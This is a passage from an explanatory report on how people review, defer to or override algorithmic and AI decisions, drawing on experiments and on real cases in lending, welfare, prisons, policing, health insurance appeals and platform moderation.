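Twenty years later, Green and Chen studied the question in criminal justice in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They asked online participants to predict how risky it would be to release defendants before trial, with or without a computer's risk score. People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. They were also poor judges of the score's accuracy and their own. The scores led them to raise their risk predictions for Black defendants and lower them for white ones.

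So the participants departed from the score rather than simply deferring to it. They did this often enough to lose some of its accuracy, and their changes didn't reliably improve the decisions. Reviewer B did the same in the example above.

In a much larger experiment, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into groups with and without an AI assistant built for their courts. Judges who got the assistant along with training in how to use it were more likely to adopt it. But adopting the assistant is not the same as deferring to it, since a judge could use it every day and still reject most of its suggestions.

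### Following the advice that fits

People may also accept a system's advice when it matches what they already believe and check it when it doesn't. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) calls this *selective adherence*. It reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with between 605 and 1,345 participants each. Participants assessed teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

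People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three experiments, so there was no sign of automation bias in that sense. In two of the experiments, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. In the first of these two, people were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human made no significant difference.

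When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with civil servants, the selective pattern did not appear, although people often cite this work as evidence that officials show it. They ran the repeat soon after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also be less prone to the pattern in general.

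There is better evidence of a milder kind of selectivity among officials. In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested Dutch police officers on a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not change their trust.

The European professionals were selective too. They overrode the fair system in favour of applicants who suited their own preferences, and followed the generic system more often when its advice matched those preferences. The AI doesn't seem to have made this worse, since their preferences affected their choices about as much with advice as without it.

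Selective adherence is hard to detect from totals. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 equally doubtful refusals, half of them for applicants from a group the reviewer distrusts. The reviewer overrides 2 of the 50 refusals for that group and 18 of the 50 for other applicants. The overall override rate of 20% could look like independent judgement, even though the reviewer was much less willing to reconsider refusals for the distrusted group.

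### When people don't trust the machine

Researchers have also long documented the opposite failing, which is relying too little on a system. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's, with money depending on the result. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. People seem to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's.

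Doctors also sometimes fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through up to six cases in an hour. Doctors with a language model and their usual resources had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only the usual resources, a difference small enough to be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

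Distrust may be only part of the explanation. The doctors had to question the model themselves, and the researchers who tested it without doctors may have asked it better questions. The doctors in Pakistan, by contrast, could consult a finished recommendation for each case, and it is probably easier to defer to an answer already on the screen than to one you have to work to get.

The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on algorithm aversion have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. This count is weak evidence of how large the effect is, and researchers who study aversion or automation bias are likely to choose situations where they expect to see it. Experimenters can produce either one fairly dependably by changing what people know about the system and how good the alternative is.

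A reviewer's distrust of the system could help someone who has asked for a review, because a sceptical officer is more likely to check the applicant's bank statement. But the same officer may disregard a score that correctly favours an applicant.

### What makes deference more or less likely

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable. Expertise also matters, but less than one might hope.

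The clearest figures on expertise come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

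| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the system's suggestions were correct, so an employer observing routine work would have seen little reason to pay for experience. Experience made a clear difference only when the system was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of those mammograms.

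Soldiers also followed wrong advice less often than civilians. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. The analysis covered only easy items that the AI got wrong, so most people could presumably have found the right answer alone. The odds of following the wrong advice were about 61% lower for the West Point participants. For example, if 30 in 100 members of the public had followed it, about 14 in 100 from West Point would have. People's general beliefs about AI made no significant difference. The comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of the kind of person who gets into West Point.

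In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one about 7% of the time, with or without time pressure. When they were hurried, their estimates ended up further from the truth, but there were too few such cases for a proper statistical test, so this is only a hint. The pathologists were also experts who had made their own estimates before seeing the AI's, whereas an officer with 20 seconds per application doesn't have time to form a view that the score could change.

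*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify independently. *Trusting the Tool* adds that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. An officer can easily check "Your score fell because of a missed payment in March" against a bank statement, but may also be convinced by "Your score fell because of your overall spending pattern", which is harder to check.

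A system that is usually right gives people good reason to trust it and little practice in spotting its mistakes. At an error rate of 5%, a reviewer encounters a mistake once in every 20 cases on average, and at 1%, once in every 100. What people learn also depends on which mistakes they see. A loan officer eventually hears about borrowers who were approved and didn't repay, but almost never about someone who was refused and would have repaid. The officer could become more suspicious of the system's approvals while continuing to trust its refusals. In interviews, the professionals in the European study said they wanted feedback on whether the AI-supported decisions were correct, and clearer guidance on when to override the system.

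Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's follow-up to their flight experiment, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), found that people made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Offices often make people answer for something else. An officer who approves a loan below the cut-off may have to explain it to a manager if the loan fails, but nobody asks about a loan that the officer wrongly refused in line with the score. In the European interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair.

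### From the laboratory to the office

Systems used in experiments make far more mistakes than most organisations would tolerate. The mammogram suggestions were wrong in 30% of the cases that counted, and the flawed medical advice in half. Researchers need frequent errors, or the experiment would take months. It isn't clear whether real reviewers would defer more or less than the people in these experiments. People who see several mistakes in an hour may become suspicious, so real reviewers, who see very few, could defer more. But the radiologists were new to their system, and a reviewer who has used one for three years may know exactly where it goes wrong, and so could defer less.

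Little was at stake in most of these experiments. The European professionals earned about €5 on average, depending on how the person they chose performed, and no applicant lost a job or a home. Real consequences might make reviewers more careful, but they might also make them more likely to defer to the score if they would be blamed for overriding it rather than for following it.

The experimental tasks leave out much of a reviewer's job. Participants in the hiring and lending experiments could not telephone an applicant or ask for another document, and the European professionals said their value lay in judging an applicant's particular situation. An experiment that gives the person and the system the same six facts tests whether the person can outperform the system at its own task. In the loan case, the officer catches the mistake by opening a document the system never used.

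The doctors in Pakistan used GPT-4o, which is well behind the models of late 2026. Newer systems probably make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be harder for a reviewer to notice.

A trial in working clinics gives some evidence that reviewers don't always defer to the system. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with those of doctors who did not, and found no detectable difference in their history-taking, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The doctors don't appear to have copied the chatbot's conclusions. But the researchers hadn't planted any errors in the assessments, so the trial didn't measure how many the doctors would have caught.

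## What do records of real decisions show?

A lender could count how often its officers override the score before making a decision, and how often reviewers change a decision after the applicant contests it. If officers override 10 of every 1,000 scores, that rate covers all applicants, while a rate of 40 changes per 100 contested refusals covers only those who asked for a review. Neither rate gives the share of decisions that were wrong.

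### Job centres, prisons and police

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. Clerks could reject the result, but early statistics indicated that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Most clerks lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

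About 30% of people were put in the third group, which was for those with the most serious difficulties, and job centres offered them little in practice. They had no legal right to challenge the result or demand human intervention, so the clerk was their main protection.

The low override rate doesn't mean that clerks trusted the system. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres said the profiling was useless in their daily work. The rate may also miss some of the clerks' influence. They interviewed each person and matched the answers to options on a list, including 22 for the main obstacle to finding work. A clerk who wanted a different result could perhaps have picked a different option, which the statistics wouldn't have counted as an override. AlgorithmWatch found that in many areas clerks effectively left the decision to the computer, while in others they treated the score as one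 part of a broader assessment.

*How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, found that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology affected how well staff could oversee the system. Earlier research had focused on the limits of human attention and judgement. The government agreed to scrap the system by December 2019, after a critical state audit and a ruling by the Constitutional Court.

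Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, the risk that an inmate will reoffend. About 100 staff act as "validators", who decide whether the risk level fits the information that colleagues entered. Jordi Camps, a Catalan official, said that the validators' result matches the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. He gave this estimate in an interview, and his department had published no statistics to support it.

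The newspaper Ara reports that the Catalan government puts the tool's success rate at between 75% and 80%. If that means 20 to 25 of every 100 results are wrong, validators who change at most five must leave at least 15 wrong ones in place. This calculation is rough because it isn't clear how the government measures success. Blaming the validators for all 15 would also be unfair, since nobody can know in advance which inmates will reoffend.

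Spanish police use another tool, VioGén, to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. According to Euronews (2024), it calculates a score from 35 factors, and it rated one woman low risk before her husband killed her. Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the automatic rating in about 95% of cases. Officers could not lower the rating, which may explain some of that agreement. But they could raise it if they thought a woman was in more danger, and the figure suggests that few did.

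### A tool that asks for reasons only from those who disagree

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend what officials should do next in a case. In 2024, the campaign group Privacy International publicised documents it had obtained about the tool. The documents indicated that officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but not why they accepted one. The government said that a human remained responsible for every decision.

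Suppose an official handles 40 cases a day and must spend ten minutes writing an explanation each time they reject a recommendation. Rejecting six would take an hour, while accepting all 40 would add no time. A busy official therefore has a reason to agree even without trusting the system. The file also can't show whether anyone assessed the cases in which the official agreed, which is why the ICO wants reviewers to explain those decisions too.

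No published override rate for this tool has emerged, so the effect of the rule on officials' behaviour is unknown.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second denial

Over two months in 2022, doctors at the health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 requests for payment through a process called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal company documents. The US news organisation ProPublica reported this in an investigation with The Capitol Forum. The reviews took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total, but would have taken 25,000 hours at five minutes a claim.

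Cigna's PxDx software checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the treatment necessary. If it isn't, the software marks the claim for denial and a doctor signs the denial. Former employees said that doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patients' records. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, or about 3,000 every working day.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but wouldn't answer detailed questions about the numbers. Cigna Healthcare (2023) later said that PxDx is simple matching software, not AI or an algorithm, and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. According to the company, the review takes place after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care, and most patients pay nothing extra if Cigna denies the claim.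 It also said these denials make up less than 1% of all its claims.

Those points bear on how much harm the process does, but they don't explain how a doctor could assess a claim in 1.2 seconds. Whether the software counts as AI also matters little here, because a doctor who signs whatever a simple list produces is doing the same thing as an officer who refuses every applicant below 580.

The patients' lawsuit against Cigna has not yet established what happened. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits but let the patients rewrite them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that the judge let at least some plaintiffs continue with claims of unfair competition and breach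 of fiduciary duty, because Cigna's own terms required a doctor to evaluate the need for care. The alleged conduct would therefore be unlawful if it took place. In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence, and they proposed a timetable that runs into 2027 in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A similar lawsuit concerns UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary naviHealth manages care for people leaving hospital. Its nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to cut off cover, although the company had promised in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide.

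UnitedHealth Group denies this in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physiotherapists, can approve cover, but only its roughly 122 doctors can deny it, and they do so without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators may use the tool to help decide when to review a patient's stay.

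That last use could matter even if the rest of the account is accurate. If the tool predicts a stay of 14 days, a coordinator may schedule a review for day 14 and refer the patient to a doctor then. The doctor might never see the prediction, but it would have influenced when the question of ending cover came up. No court has decided whether this led to wrongful denials.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over evidence that might eventually settle the dispute. This includes documents on how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data.

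The order also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth brought in the new contractor and the new tool together, the timing of the increase doesn't establish which of them was responsible. In August 2026, the case had not yet reached the stage where the court decides whether it can proceed as a class action, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026).

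### Judges and screeners who departed from the score

People making real decisions don't always follow a system's advice. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia, where judges receive a risk score for some people convicted of nonviolent felonies. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But judges often used their discretion, and they were systematically lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool tended to rate as high risk. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that using the scores reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to rely on them less over time.

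The score predicts reoffending, but a judge also has to consider what sentence someone deserves. Many people think youth makes an offender less blameworthy, so it would be a mistake to count leniency towards young offenders as error.

Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) examined bail decisions in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score and made release without a cash payment the default for people at low or moderate risk. It found that judges overrode that default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate risk level. A high override rate in those courts would therefore have been poor evidence of careful review.

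The best evidence of useful departures from an algorithm's advice comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared staff decisions from that time with the scores families should have received. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

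This is close to an experiment with planted errors, except that the families were real and nobody planned the errors. The staff still followed some of the incorrect scores, but evidently they could often tell that something was wrong, probably because they had the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves.

The Polish clerks may also have concentrated their few changes on the worst mistakes, but nobody published the data needed to find out.

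### Medicare denials and appeals

The largest set of public figures on challenged decisions comes from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that many older Americans choose instead of government-run Medicare. These plans often require *prior authorization*, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. Some insurers use AI to review these requests, but the public totals don't separate those cases from the rest, so they are evidence about appeals in general and only indirectly about AI.

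Medicare Advantage insurers decided almost 53 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million (7.7%), according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

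In 2025, insurers denied between 12% and 18% of standard requests across Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and Affordable Care Act plans, according to another KFF analysis, reported in WVOC's *Insurer Denials Rise In Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, And Obamacare Plans* (2026). That range excludes urgent requests and covers other kinds of plan, so it isn't directly comparable with the 7.7% figure.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers studied denied 12% of requests. According to a summary by PALTmed (2026), an association for professionals in this field, patients and providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

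The table shows what happened to every 1,000 denials. The last row is for the government's own Medicare scheme, which requires prior authorization for far fewer services.

| Per 1,000 denials | Appealed | Reversed | Upheld on appeal | Never appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 115 | 93 | 22 | 885 |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing admission, June 2024 | 180 | 171 | 9 | 820 |
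| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 64 | 18 | 46 | 936 |

An insurer could truthfully report that it reverses four in five appealed denials, or that it reverses fewer than one in ten of all its denials, because most people who are denied never appeal. Nobody has looked at their cases a second time.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't, since someone with strong evidence and a determined doctor has more reason to appeal than someone whose request was doubtful. An 81% success rate on appeal therefore doesn't show that about 81% of all denials were wrong.

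Two imaginary insurers each issue 1,000 denials. At insurer A, 100 of the denials are wrong. Nearly all the patients with wrong denials realise it, and 93 of them appeal and win. Another 22 people appeal against correct denials and lose. At insurer B, 807 of the denials are wrong, but hardly anyone understands the denial letter. There, 115 people appeal more or less at random, and 93 win and 22 lose. Both insurers would publish the same figures, although A has left seven wrong denials uncorrected and B has left 714.

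The original complaint against UnitedHealth made this mistake when it alleged that nH Predict had an error rate of over 90%, based on the share of denials reversed on appeal. It also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On those figures, two people in every 1,000 would appeal and both would probably win, which is very little evidence about the other 998.

Estimating the error rate requires checking a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed them. For an earlier report, the inspector general had experts examine such a sample of 250 prior authorization denials by 15 large insurers. They found that 13% were wrong, according to the American Physical Therapy Association (APTA, 2022).

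If that rate still held, 130 of every 1,000 denials would be wrong. If all 93 reversals in the first row of the table corrected mistakes, 37 of the other 907 denials would be wrong, or about 4%. If only half did, about 83 would be wrong, or 9%. Both percentages are far below 81%. But with 4.1 million denials a year, even 37 in 1,000 would leave about 150,000 wrong denials uncorrected each year.

These estimates are rough because the denials in the sample dated from 2019, insurers' practices may have changed since, and the average combines types of care that differ widely. For skilled nursing admissions, insurers reversed 171 of every 1,000 denials, which is more than 130 even without counting wrong denials that nobody challenged. AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* quotes the inspector general as saying that the reversal rate "raises concerns about denials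 that were not appealed". That concern is reasonable, but 95% is not an estimate of how many of those denials were wrong.

### Other reasons for a reversal

A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents the insurer needed. In the loan case, if a reviewer approves the loan after seeing new payslips, the first officer may still have read the original file correctly.

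Insurers may also reverse their own denials for tactical reasons. If an insurer upholds a denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there would harm the plan's public quality rating. KFF suggests that insurers that expect few appeals may prefer to reverse denials at the first stage. If so, a high reversal rate would partly reflect insurers' reluctance to defend their decisions to an independent reviewer.

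Differences between insurers and services are hard to interpret for the same reasons. Centene reversed 95.5% of the denials that people appealed in 2024, and Kaiser reversed 51%. Centene may have made worse initial decisions or been more willing to change them. ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs* reports that insurers reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term hospital care and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. Those denials may have been sounder than the ones for nursing care, or the appeals may have been less likely to get a fair hearing.

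According to the inspector general's report, naviHealth processed half of all requests for skilled nursing admission and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers handled requests themselves. The American Hospital Association (AHA) says insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials on appeal. These figures may not be evidence against nH Predict, because UnitedHealth Group says that its coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorization in May 2023, a year before the decisions in the report, and that its doctors never relied on it to deny these requests. If so, people made those denials without the tool. The figures also concern admission, whereas much of the lawsuit is about ending cover for patients already in a facility.

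A person who keeps appealing can also get a different answer at a later stage. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to prove without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been necessary, ProPublica reports. If he had stopped after the first appeal, his case would have appeared in the statistics as an upheld denial. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx denial.

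### Appeals to online platforms

The figures for the Digital Services Act are much larger. According to the European Commission, users in the EU have challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. Platforms made many billions of decisions over the same period, so the selection problem is at least as severe as for Medicare. Someone who loses a business account is much more likely to complain than someone who loses a comment.

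Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies looked at more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Very few people went that far, and they may well have had unusually strong cases, so the figure doesn't show that outsiders are more generous than platforms' own staff.

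### What organisations report, and what they leave out

Most of the available UK figures come from surveys. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. The ICO concludes from this that oversight varies widely.

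The survey covered all kinds of AI, including uses that involve no decision about a person, and the organisations were reporting on their own practices. The employer in the ICO's case study could truthfully say that it checks outputs, even though its manager only glances at the candidates marked red before rejecting them.

According to the same assessment, only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024, compared with 10% of large ones. The ICO thinks automation is more common than this, because many organisations describe their systems as "decision support" if a person has some part in the process. 91% of UK adults are concerned about computers making important decisions without human input. The survey question didn't cover decisions that a person merely signs, which might also concern them.

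Data protection law doesn't require a UK or EU lender to publish how often its officers override the score, how many people ask for a review, or how many decisions change as a result. By contrast, the Digital Services Act generally requires online platforms to report how many complaints they receive, how many decisions they reverse and how accurate their automated moderation is.

Even detailed reports can omit what matters most to the person affected. In November 2026 UnitedHealth published a review of how its insurance arm develops the medical policies that inform approvals and denials. *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that the review found minor problems but didn't evaluate how staff apply those policies to patients. Medicare's public data also lack detail, because insurers report totals for each contract without separating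 them by type of care or plan. The government began a pilot in 2026 to collect more detail and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

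## What makes human review work better, and is it worth having?

A lender that finds its officers accepting wrong scores can change what the screen shows, the training or the workload. Many changes will make officers override the system more often, but that helps only if the extra overrides are mainly of wrong scores. Few of the remedies researchers have tested reliably achieve this.

### Judging the case before seeing the score

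An officer who records a provisional decision before seeing the score may be less swayed by it. The EDPS suggests this for decisions that aren't urgent, and says some radiologists already work this way.

Human review helps less than one might expect. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people chose an answer, saw an AI's suggestion and could then choose again. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer in about half of the cases where it was right and in a third of the cases where it was wrong.

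A firm first opinion can also lead people to reject good advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI system. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's, even after accounting for whether the person or the AI was right. The analysis was small and exploratory, but it suggests that an officer who has already written "refuse" may be reluctant to accept a score that favours the applicant.

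*From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which doctors saw an AI's diagnosis either before or after making their own. Both groups scored higher than doctors who had only the usual resources, by 9.9 percentage points when the AI's diagnosis came first and 6.8 when it came second. The three-point difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. These are overall scores, so it might still help for doctors to make their own diagnosis first in the few cases where the AI is wrong.

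### Prompts that slow people down

*Cognitive forcing* means designing the screen so that people have to think before they can accept the AI's advice. They may have to wait for it, ask for it or commit to their own answer before seeing it. The idea comes from fields like medicine, where a doctor may have to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

The best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), compared three forcing designs with two ordinary kinds of explanation among 199 participants. The forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, and they helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't.

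However, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the forcing designs also made people rely less on correct advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that participants often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Officers will probably learn to click through a prompt that appears on every file.

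*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which three forcing designs didn't reduce the bias that came from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't much like effortful thinking. The 373 participants assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, a task closer to judging a loan applicant than many laboratory puzzles are.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Many organisations try to help reviewers by showing why the system reached its result. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that explanations didn't improve people's use of an AI's predictions and led them to trust its recommendations more, even when these were wrong. The EDPS cites another 2021 experiment, in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Their accuracy fell significantly when a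 wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

The exception is an explanation that makes the output easy to check. *AI Watchdog* reports that this condition held across five studies with 731 people.

Recent experiments with richer displays are discouraging. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), giving participants more detailed advice or explanations in ordinary language changed how often they followed correct advice, but had no detectable effect on how often they overrode wrong advice. Overall, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those.

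A better display can still save time. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the screen people use to check the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. With the new screen, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate. If a lender surveyed its officers after a similar redesign, they would probably call it a success even if their accuracy hadn't improved.

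Showing how confident the system is doesn't seem to help much either. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled results from 106 experiments and found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

### Training and planted mistakes

The EDPS says training should include cases that the system got wrong, because seeing failures can reduce automation bias. But training can't remove the bias completely. Green cites research in which it persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output, and the doctors misled by ChatGPT in Pakistan had all received AI training.

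The effect of seeing a failure may also wear off very quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came straight after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but if alertness fades this fast, annual training won't do much for an officer reviewing decisions months later.

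Airports deal with this by sometimes inserting a fictional weapon into the X-ray image of a bag, then telling the screener right away whether they caught it. A lender could do the same by giving reviewers an invented applicant whose low score rests on an entry that the bank statement disproves.

Suppose the lender plants an error in one file in 50. An officer who handles 100 files a day would see 40 planted errors in 20 working days. If the officer catches ten, the lender knows that this officer misses about three-quarters of such errors. It couldn't learn this from how often the officer agrees with the score, or by asking the officer. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were often highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the outcome didn't correct their confidence in the next round.

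Planting errors is more convincing as a way to measure officers' vigilance than as a way to improve it, because an officer who has just caught a planted error may relax again after the next ordinary file. The planted errors also have to look real and cover more than one kind of mistake, or officers will learn to spot them instead of real errors.

### More time, and reasons for agreeing

Reviewing 100 files takes about half an hour at 20 seconds each, but more than eight hours at five minutes each. Reviewers need time to open a bank statement before they can check it, but there is surprisingly little evidence that extra time is enough. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who caught defects tended to spend longer on the task, though they may have taken longer because they had noticed something. The pathologists in an earlier experiment abandoned correct answers about as often without time pressure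 as with it.

Targets can also cancel out the benefit of giving reviewers more time. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare claimants' reported income with tax data and sent them debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their targets rewarded volume, and many processed them without a proper review. If a lender halves its officers' caseload but still ranks them by files closed, some will review each file just as quickly as before and finish early.

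If officers have to give a written reason whether they agree or disagree with the AI, agreeing no longer saves them from writing one. In 2021 Green listed written justifications for overrides among the measures that still needed testing, and tests of reasons for agreement still seem scarce. The nearest evidence is about rewarding accuracy rather than asking for reasons. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants could decline to answer, but almost nobody did once they had access to AI advice. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, people asked for advice less, overrode it more and gave more accurate answers.

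Extra scepticism was likely to help in those experiments because the advice was usually wrong, but it could do harm when a score is right 95% of the time. The finding about "I don't know" may be more useful to a lender, which could add a third button to the officer's screen for requesting a document from the applicant.

A second reviewer is another option. If two officers each miss 40% of wrong scores, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 16%. But two officers looking at the same score and the same incomplete file will tend to miss the same things. The EDPS says that having them judge without seeing each other's decision reduces the influence of the first opinion, but a second reviewer also roughly doubles the cost.

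### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

A lender can give officers more time for each file by sending them fewer files. The system handles the cases where its confidence is high and sends the rest to the officers.

Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers works better when the system is least confident about the cases it is likely to get wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. That is 96 more files to review in every 1,000 cases, a difference that a buyer would not have seen by comparing the systems' accuracy.

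This arrangement would miss our applicant's problem, because the system treats the credit record as accurate. The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will refer unusual cases to a person, since they often fail to detect the cases they can't handle reliably. It suggests building in specific triggers, such as a conflict between someone's declared income and the records.

People whom the system refuses automatically must still be able to ask for a review. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) accepts that lower-risk uses may justify lighter checks, but it wants more formal and fail-safe checks where the risk to people is high.

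### When do people and AI do better together?

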